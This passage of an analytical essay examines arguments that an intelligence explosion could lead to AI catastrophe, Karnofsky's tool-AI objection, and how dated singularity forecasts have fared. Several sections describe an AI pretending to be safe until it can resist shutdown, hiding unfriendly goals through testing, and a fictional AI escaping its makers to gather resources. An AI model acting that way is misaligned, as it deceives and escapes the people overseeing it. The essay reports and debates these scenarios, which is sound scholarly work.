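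Caplan was not very worried, largely because he did not imagine one AI outmatching everyone. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because many governments would deliberately build them that way. He thought this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. His view is reasonable if AIs remain tools of governments, because governments can deter one another and depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. Neither restraint would apply to an AI that could defeat all the governments together.

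Some obvious precautions challenge the fifth premise, that nobody could correct the AI. One is to confine a dangerous AI, for example by denying it internet access. Muehlhauser and Bostrom replied in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that this would generally set human intelligence against a greater one. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and Singularity Institute donor, suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it behaves abnormally. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such work so long before anyone needed it.

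A tripwire works only if the AI does something abnormal before it is strong enough to ignore the shutdown. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until then, because its builders would otherwise destroy it. A superintelligence could probably do this well. An AI that was only slightly better than people at planning might make mistakes, and its builders could learn from them if they had enough time before the next AI.

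### Neither idea entails the other

A fast takeoff and an unfriendly AI can each occur without the other. Catastrophe is possible with both, with only one, or with neither, but it takes different forms.

| | Friendly goals | Unfriendly goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | New weapons and new ways to seize power arrive before laws and governments can adapt. People may do terrible damage before the AI is in a position to help. | One AI overpowers everyone within days or months. Most people find out too late to respond. |
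| **Slow takeoff** | Friendly AIs are widespread, but people start wars with new technology, or a careless group later builds an unfriendly AI. | AIs gradually take over the economy and government. People see warning signs but depend on the AIs too much to switch them off. |

Early writers concentrated on a fast takeoff with unfriendly goals. The opposite case, a slow takeoff with friendly goals, is the safest, though people could still destroy themselves, as they could without AI.

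A catastrophe could still happen with Friendly AI. Such an AI is good for humanity by definition, but the definition covers only the AI's goals and actions, not everything that happens around it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several dangers that good alignment would not remove, including new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, and races to grab resources in space, and argues that people cannot always leave these problems for later AIs to solve. The danger is greater if the AI is aligned only with its owners, who may be the people trying to seize power.

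The slow, unfriendly case received less attention, but people in the circle knew about it. In a discussion of *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, one LessWrong member expected an intelligence explosion to take years or decades. Another answered that the arguments about unfriendly AI "are not dependent on a fast intelligence explosion". A commenter on *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* explained how this could be true. Even if AI stops getting much smarter, people can run it on huge numbers of existing processors, so it can still "explode in terms of pervasiveness and power". A company might let AIs handle its purchasing, then its hiring, then its strategy, because competitors that did so were doing better. The managers would never hand over control in a single decision, but after twenty years they might no longer be able to run the company themselves.

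Yudkowsky's chapter explains why a slow takeoff is not automatically safer. If the first powerful AI determines the future, one careful group has to succeed once. If AIs develop together and keep one another in check, most of them have to be Friendly. In the worst case, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely, any single unfriendly AI can destroy the world even when Friendly ones surround it, so every AI has to be Friendly. He compared building AIs under those conditions to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up. If each new AI had a 95% chance of being Friendly, the chance that the first fifty would all be Friendly is less than 8%.

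Neither idea entails the other, but the speed of takeoff can affect the chance that an AI is Friendly. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Takeoff*, says that a Friendly AI should emerge more easily if people keep control while it develops. Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and that the chance of unfriendly goals is 80% in a fast one and 40% in a slow one. The overall chance of unfriendly goals is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. Ruling out a fast takeoff would lower it only to 40%.

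*What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the Singularity Institute to estimate the two things separately. It also mentioned a third kind of AI, neither friendly nor unfriendly but "abulic", meaning it has no will of its own. The table has no place for such an AI, and some critics thought it was the kind people would build.

### If nobody can foresee anything, nobody can foresee doom

Vinge's idea of the singularity creates a problem for anyone who warns of catastrophe. If people can know nothing about what happens after superhuman minds arrive, they cannot know that it will be bad.

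Someone who knew nothing about what would happen could not say how likely doom was, because the answer depends on how they count the possible outcomes, and they would have no reason to prefer one way of counting over another. If they treat every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms as equally likely, humanity is almost certain to die, since very few of those arrangements contain living people. But they could instead list two outcomes, survival and extinction, and give each a 50% chance.

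Bostrom, Hanson and Nielsen all rejected the strong claim in their comments for the 1998 exchange, each for a different reason. Bostrom pointed out that the claim is that people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, not just that they know little. If so, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell which of their actions would help.

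Bostrom offered a "track hypothesis" in its place. A superintelligence has values and the power to make the world fit them. The people who build it probably choose from a fairly small number of plausible values, so the future has a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to a world that contains as much as possible of one valued thing. Somebody who knew the values could predict the destination, though the details might still be baffling. If the superintelligence valued pleasure, for instance, nobody today could say what physical structure would contain the most of it, or imagine what it would feel like.

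The hypothesis also makes some disasters predictable, though Bostrom did not present it as a warning. If a superintelligence values only park benches, people can predict that it will leave no room for humanity, even if they have no idea how it will make the benches.

Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people can think abstractly and can work in groups that understand things no single member does. He noted that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He expected the view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at a wall, and he begged Vinge to stop calling the future unknowable because the word discouraged clever people from thinking about it.

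Hanson's argument shows that people could probably understand a superhuman mind if someone explained it to them, but that is different from predicting what it will do. A chess player can follow a grandmaster's winning plan after the game even if they could not have predicted it.

Nielsen thought "unpredictable" would have to mean giving equal probability to every possible future, which people rarely need to do. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. Nielsen also suggested using physics to rule out some futures, since even a dominant AI would have to obey physical limits. Relativity almost certainly forbids signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts available since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

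Nielsen's examples refute the claim that people can know nothing about the future after the singularity. But they provide little evidence about whether the singularity will be a catastrophe, because an AI that cannot send signals faster than light could still kill everyone.

The argument for catastrophe relies on a claim in Yudkowsky's chapter that an intelligent system's results can be predictable even when its methods are not, as long as one knows what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky imagined a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could not predict any of the turns, but he could confidently predict that they would arrive at the airport. Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar point with an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can calculate the path of each molecule.

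The argument for catastrophe depends on Good's idea of the singularity, not the strong form of Vinge's. Good predicted that machines would become steadily better at designing machines. If they also keep their goals, people can predict something about how they will change the world. The strong form of Vinge's claim rules out predicting either the machines' improvement or its effects.

However, a weaker form of Vinge's idea supports the fifth premise. Suppose the passenger wants to stop the driver from reaching the airport and has to block the right road in advance. He needs to know the route as well as the destination. Similarly, people who cannot foresee an AI's methods may be unable to stop it, even if they know exactly what its goal is.

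How well we can predict an AI's behavior depends on how well we know its goal. If nobody knows the goal, the forecast of catastrophe depends on the claim that most of the goals the AI might end up with are incompatible with human survival. Critics such as Goertzel rejected that claim, denying that engineers would pick a mind at random.

### Do the premises multiply away?

A reader can find all five premises fairly plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all of them to be true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

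In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute's scenario was much more specific than it first appeared, because it required so many separate things to happen.

One reply is that the premises are not independent. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true can be as high as 80%, if they tend to be true or false together, or as low as zero, if exactly one is false in every case. The correct method is to multiply the chances of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. Suppose that the chances of the first two are 80% each. If superintelligence does arrive soon after human-level AI, the chance that it will outmatch everyone and the chance that nobody will be able to correct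 it might each rise to 95%. With an 80% chance of unfriendly goals, the chance that all five premises are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 46%.

Correlation can also lower the total. Training on human writing made capable AI easier to build, which supports the first premise, but it also gave AI a detailed picture of human values, which weakens the fourth. Anyone who uses correlation to defend the argument has to count such cases too.

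Another reply is that several routes can lead to catastrophe. If the five premises together have a 33% chance, and there is a 20% chance of a slower catastrophe whenever they fail, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 46%. Starting from 3%, the total is about 22%, and nearly all of it comes from the slower route. The reply therefore supports worry about AI in general but is a poor defence of the intelligence explosion. The other routes also depend on premises, whose probabilities the critic can multiply in the same way.

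Yudkowsky later added that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example was Nate Silver, an American election forecaster who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each stage and put his overall chance at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, which does not by itself prove the forecast wrong. But the method was faulty, because a candidate who gets through the early stages has shown that he is stronger than he seemed and should be given better odds in the later ones.

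Caplan wanted Yudkowsky to give an unconditional probability with a time frame, as the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock recommends. People could then compare Yudkowsky's record with other people's, although nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. An unconditional probability would also show whether he had multiplied the probabilities of the steps in his argument.

The objection works well against people who say doom is nearly certain, because they need every premise to be nearly certain too. To get 95% from five independent premises, each has to be about 99% likely. But the objection does not show that people can ignore the danger. Engineers would not open a bridge with a 3% chance of collapsing, and a 3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

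### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky's other two main objections were about the institute's plans. One, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces for separate discussion, was that an AI designed to be Friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI, believed it was Friendly and switched it on. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that the result would be as bad as if the AI had been unfriendly, because complicated, untested plans usually contain mistakes.

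Karnofsky accepted for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could overpower everyone and that small errors in its goals could be fatal. He concluded that nobody should build one on the strength of a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares said something similar in 2025, though they did not think a safer design was available.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which Karnofsky used Google Maps to explain the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps was much better than he was at planning routes, but it has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world. It displays a route, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive the car. Karnofsky suggested that a very powerful AI could work like Google Maps, by describing the best plan, its likely effects and some alternatives. If people built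 AI this way, the fourth premise would not apply, because the AI would have no goals that could be unfriendly.

Yudkowsky answered for the institute, with help from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He argued that "just show me the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to program. The AI would need to work out what the user wants, model the world, search for plans, and explain the best one, and any of these steps could go wrong. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader about a tool that only displays text but chooses the text for its effect. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The tool displays a message that the disease is incurable and that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment.

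This example works only if the tool selects its answers by predicting how the user will react to them. Google Maps does not do this, and a designer could try to avoid building a tool that does. The problem in Yudkowsky's other example is harder to avoid. An AI recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cure for cancer, but no human can check whether the protein will fold as predicted. The user then has to trust the AI or give up the cure, and a person who approves plans without understanding them is a weak safeguard.

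Yudkowsky also doubted that people would keep AIs as tools. Cars correct skids without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than a person could read a request for approval. A system administrator made the same point in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He usually began with a program that answered a question. Once it was reliable, he let it act with as little human input as possible, because he had other work to do.

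Companies later did the same with language models. The chatbots of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected, and researchers could study them before they could do much in the world. Companies then let the models run programs, browse the web and work for hours without supervision, because this made them more useful. Karnofsky was right that capable AI could start out as a tool, and his critics were right that people would then turn it into an agent. Neither development shows that agents will have unfriendly goals, since these agents mostly do what users ask.

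The institute conceded more on other points. Muehlhauser said that some of Karnofsky's objections were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence as an organisation, and that the rest were "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the objection about tool AI in the second group. Yudkowsky replied that tool AI had not been an obvious proposal, since Good, Minsky and Vinge had not made it, and that the institute could not discuss every idea in advance. Both answers are fair, but they also show that the argument had faced little outside criticism after more than a decade.

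One reader drew a harsher conclusion from Muehlhauser's admission that the institute had neglected advice found in basic books on running a charity. The reader asked how likely it was that the institute, having ignored those experts, had also ignored the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This is a weak argument about AI, because people who manage a charity badly can still reason well. But it was a sensible question for a donor, who had to rely on the institute's judgement about probabilities that nobody could check.

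### Does the 2025 book still need an explosion?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not have to show that anyone will build a superintelligence. Their argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement either. It would still apply if companies reached superintelligence through bigger data centres and better training, without AI doing any of the research. They regard an intelligence explosion as a likely way for superintelligence to arrive, but not the only one.

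They rely mostly on the fourth and fifth premises. Companies train their AIs without designing them in detail, so nobody directly chooses what the AIs want. The book's fictional scenario also differs from the hard takeoff of Yudkowsky's earlier writing. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and gathers money, computers and human helpers while it is still far from all-powerful. It becomes vastly more intelligent only late in the story.

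The book replaces the explosion with a gap between "before" and "after". Before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, engineers can experiment on it and learn from their mistakes. After that, a mistake is fatal, so their methods have to work the first time. That moment must come if AI keeps improving, whether the improvement takes a week or thirty years.

The danger at that moment still depends on the speed of takeoff. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, engineers can test their methods on an AI that is nearly as strong as the first deadly one. If an intelligence explosion makes an AI a thousand times more capable in a month, their latest tests will have been on a very different AI.

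Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a small increase in capability might cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that cooperates because it expects to lose a fight might stop as soon as it expects to win. This is the best reason to think the argument works without an intelligence explosion. But the AI would already need to have unfriendly goals, hide them through years of testing and judge its own strength correctly. Engineers would have some chance of catching it during those years.

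A slow takeoff also makes one AI less likely to outmatch everyone, since its rivals would have time to catch up. This would help people only if some rivals were on their side. Several unfriendly AIs of equal strength might fight one another or make a deal, and neither outcome would require them to protect people.

Without an intelligence explosion, the argument therefore needs one fewer premise, but two others become less likely. Suppose that in a fast takeoff there is a 95% chance that the first superintelligence can outmatch everyone, and a 95% chance that nobody can then correct it. The chance of both is about 90%. If each chance falls to 70% in a slow takeoff, the chance of both is 49%, before accounting for whether the AI's goals are unfriendly. Those odds would still be an excellent reason to stop building more powerful AI, but they would not justify telling people that everyone will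 die.

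## How have dated predictions of the singularity fared?

Many early writers gave dates for the singularity, although none of the five premises in the argument for catastrophe contains one. As of December 2026, some of these dates have passed and others are close.

### Good, Moravec and Vinge

I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He based this on little more than his own judgement.

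In the early 1970s, Moravec was working on simple computer vision and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow even for that. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it lacked computing power, so he estimated how much a brain uses and when people could buy that much. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates changed.

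| Date of estimate | Operations per second needed | When they would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about twenty years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

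For the third estimate, Moravec worked out that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does, and then scaled this up by the number of neurons in the whole brain. Later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got an estimate ten times as high.

Over 25 years, he pushed his expected date back by more than 40 years. The first two dates assumed crash programmes that nobody funded, so they were hardly forecasts. The later ones assumed only that computing would keep getting cheaper, and it did. In 2004, Virginia Tech passed ten trillion operations a second with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. By 2017, a single graphics card with that much computing power cost about $700.

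But a hardware forecast can date the arrival of AI only if software keeps pace. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that it would, because AI had tended to improve as quickly as researchers got faster machines. This has held up better than McCarthy's view. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, reports that Moravec, now 77, thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted. He admits one important mistake, which was to expect programmers to write each ability as a separate module, and he did not foresee that neural networks would develop abilities from data. He now doubts that people can control such systems, so although his timing was roughly right, his mistake concerned a feature that affects how dangerous AI is.

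Vinge also based his prediction on the trend in hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak to match the brain.

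Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of designing it. Something similar happened around 2005, when individual processors stopped getting much faster. The main cause was heat, however, and manufacturers kept adding processors that work side by side, which happened to suit neural networks. Vinge (2005) called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" and suggested that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware speed, so that each tenfold increase in speed would bring the same small gain.

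Bostrom (1998) used the same method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combining estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. Kurzweil also used it, with a higher figure for the brain of ten thousand trillion operations a second, and gave the most dates. One was for a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

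| Forecast | What it predicted | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Probably an ultraintelligent machine before 2001 | Missed. AI now beats experts at some kinds of mathematics, but no known machine far surpasses people at everything. |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power equal to a brain's in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 machine by 2030; "human equivalence" in 40 years | The hardware came early. Readers disagree about whether "human equivalence" meant hardware or intelligence. If it meant intelligence, the date is 2028. |
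| Moravec, 1998 | Enough hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s; human-level AI by 2040 | The hardware is here, if low-precision operations count. The rest is open. |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Right about the first date. The second is four years away. |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open. |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing power equal to a brain's for $1,000 by about 2020 | Missed by a factor of ten or more, on his own figure for the brain. |
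| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer that passes the Turing test by 2029 | Language models already pass short versions. |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open. |

The singularity as Vinge defined it still requires a mind greater than a human one, but people who accept the recent announcements that it has begun could already count his forecast as correct.

### Doomsday on a Friday

The most precise date in this literature comes from the population curve that Thorstad used as a warning. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in *Science*. In their curve, the population reaches infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday.

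Most models of population assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so each person's contribution to growth rises with the number of people. If it rises in proportion, the total grows with the square of the population, which is the growth equation for intelligence with *p* = 2. They fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years:

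N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each doubling therefore takes about half the remaining time. With 64 years left, the population doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8.

The typical error was about 7%. The three also calculated that, using the formula with the population figures of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

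| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called von Foerster "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". He and his colleagues joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, but they did not expect an infinite population. They wanted people to limit births.

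Population growth fell below the rate the formula required long before the total fell below the curve. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, and then fell, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8%. The population was still above the curve because it had grown faster than the formula required in the years after 1960. Umpleby lists his own 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. It fell behind within about a year.

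In *1960*, Alexander (2019) uses a feedback loop to explain both the good fit and the failure. More people made more inventions, and better technology fed more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into larger families. Machines replaced some of the missing labour, but they could not do research. Alexander suggests AI could repair the loop, because money would then buy researchers directly.

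A hyperbolic curve can fit two thousand years of data because the feedback behind it is real, and still fail when one link in the feedback loop breaks. The growth rate and the state of each link are better signs of whether a runaway is continuing than the totals are. The date at which the curve goes to infinity is also much less certain than the fit suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a similar curve with doomsday around 2100 also fits the population figures reasonably well. It attributes the model's failure to leaving out finite resources. The model does leave them out, but that does not explain why growth slowed while food was becoming more plentiful.

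### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step stands for a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, because the gaps between milestones get shorter.

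The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early milestones arbitrarily. The history of life contains many events that someone could call important, and a person who wants a straight line can choose the ones that lie on it. Kurzweil had already answered this kind of criticism in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he plotted fifteen lists of milestones, most of them from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The milestones on these lists also fell near a straight line.

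That reply addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil chose the points to suit himself, but not a bias that all fifteen lists might share. People who make such lists know more about recent history than about the distant past, so they will tend to count the telephone and the computer as separate milestones and a hundred million years of evolution as one.

Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge, showed in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, how much the pattern in Kurzweil's chart depends on its axes. The chart measures time backwards from the day it was drawn, so a straight line always ends on that day. Suppose someone picks one event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If the line continues, the next gaps are 9 years, 0.9 years and so on, and infinitely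 many milestones converge on the present. Someone who did the same in 1900 would have picked events from around 8100 BC, AD 900, 1800 and 1890, and the milestones would have converged on 1900.

For the same reason, the chart cannot support a singularity in 2045. If milestones were converging on that year, the gaps would shrink in proportion to the time left until 2045. Suppose each milestone halves the time left, so that successive milestones fall in 1885, 1965 and 2005. On a chart drawn in 2005, the latest gap would be 40 years, twice as long as the straight line through the older points would allow, so the line would have to bend. Kurzweil instead based his date on the falling price of computing. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

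The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepted that change had been speeding up but objected to the extrapolation. In his view, nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and growth usually follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. When such a curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% below that of the exponential, so a forecaster could hardly tell the two apart, even though the quantity can grow only another hundredfold. Modis thought Kurzweil's "knee" might be a point of this kind. World population growth did slow in this way, but Modis's argument doesn't establish where the ceiling for computing or intelligence lies. If it is far enough above the human level, growth that follows an S-curve would still reach superintelligence.

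The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed such predictions in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He wrote that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and cited domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which people had confidently imagined when he was a child. This is a good argument against treating a vivid scenario as a forecast, but a weaker one against Moravec, who had measured a trend and extended it. Pinker added that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust". That claim has held up less well, because much of the progress since then came from applying far more processing power to fairly general learning methods.

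### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away against 257 predictions made since 1950 and collected by the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 included some date for AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, even among experts. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

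They also tested what Kelly had named the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. The data did not support the law. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 predictions fell within five years of it.

The conclusion about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, not whether the predictor was an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each had predictions in both categories. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

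Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. Among researchers who worked specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The habit of putting AI about twenty years away was therefore real, but strongest among the people most enthusiastic about the subject. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which removes duplicates and doubtful entries to leave 65 predictions, also finds that people who announced a date in public tended to give one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead.

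If the forecasters had been tracking real progress, the expected wait should have shrunk as the years passed, but it did not. Even so, someone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right, and the collection's median predicted year, 2030, no longer looks foolish.

Armstrong and Sotala attributed poor forecasts to a lack of feedback rather than a lack of expertise. Experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people predicting human-level AI never do. They also distinguished "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Moore's law is an example of grind, so a forecaster who goes from faster chips to thinking machines has to show that no insight is missing, and most of them skipped that step. They listed Good's 1962 prediction, along with one of Armstrong's own, among those resting simply on the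 predictor's feelings. A later paper, which Armstrong, in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, summarises, examined five famous cases and found models more reliable than expert judgement. Moravec's calculation did better than Good's hunch, which fits this finding.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

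Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. Most people's forecasts were lower. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasts were furthest off on unsolved mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI had found. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

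Todd traces his errors to two causes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall halfway back to the old trend. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. This improvement supports Armstrong and Sotala's point about feedback, which benchmark forecasters get within months.

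The scoring covers a short period and favours things that are easy to count. Predictions about the wider economy did better, since most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. At least one well-known forecast also overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

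Forecasts still differ widely. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's site, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

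Some economists expect a longer wait. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power", and reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil because he thinks it already answers current claims. These forecasts span roughly 2027 to 2046, and Kurzweil's two main dates, 2029 and 2045, fall near the ends of that range.

### What a missed date counts against

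A missed date is evidence first against the method that produced it. Good's missed prediction is a reason to distrust hunches, and the population formula is a reason to distrust extrapolating a curve without checking whether the feedback behind it still holds. Neither shows that a machine could not improve itself.

The more firmly someone tied the idea to a date, the more a miss should lower their confidence in the idea itself. Suppose that in 1965 two people each gave a 50% chance that superintelligence was possible. The first thought that, if it was possible, it had a 60% chance of arriving by the end of the century, and the second put this at 5%. When the century ended without it, the first should have lowered the 50% to about 29%, and the second to about 49%. A believer who excuses every miss without lowering the figure at all is no longer making a prediction. Vinge avoided this by saying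 in advance what failure would look like.

Dates matter to the argument for catastrophe mainly when people use it to decide what to do. Yudkowsky, for example, set a deadline of 2010 for a seed AI because he feared nanotechnology weapons. Those weapons did not appear, so that reason for hurrying was mistaken, but the failed forecast had no bearing on whether an AI's goals would be good. An accurate forecast would not have settled that question either, since Moravec and Yudkowsky could agree about when machines would overtake people and still disagree about whether it would be a disaster.

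Timing does affect the fourth premise, that an AI's goals will be unfriendly unless people solve a hard problem first. If the solution needs another fifteen years of research, Erdil's median date falls one year before it is ready and Patel's falls eleven years before. Predicting too late a date is more dangerous for safety research than predicting too early a date, because researchers who prepare too early waste some effort, while those who plan for 2054 may need the answer in 2026.

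## Is belief in the singularity a religious belief?

Critics have long compared believers in the singularity with religious groups that have also announced dates for the end of the world. They say both groups believe that a power far greater than any human will soon end the old order and either save people or damn them, that a small group already knows what is coming, and that those who come through it will live forever.

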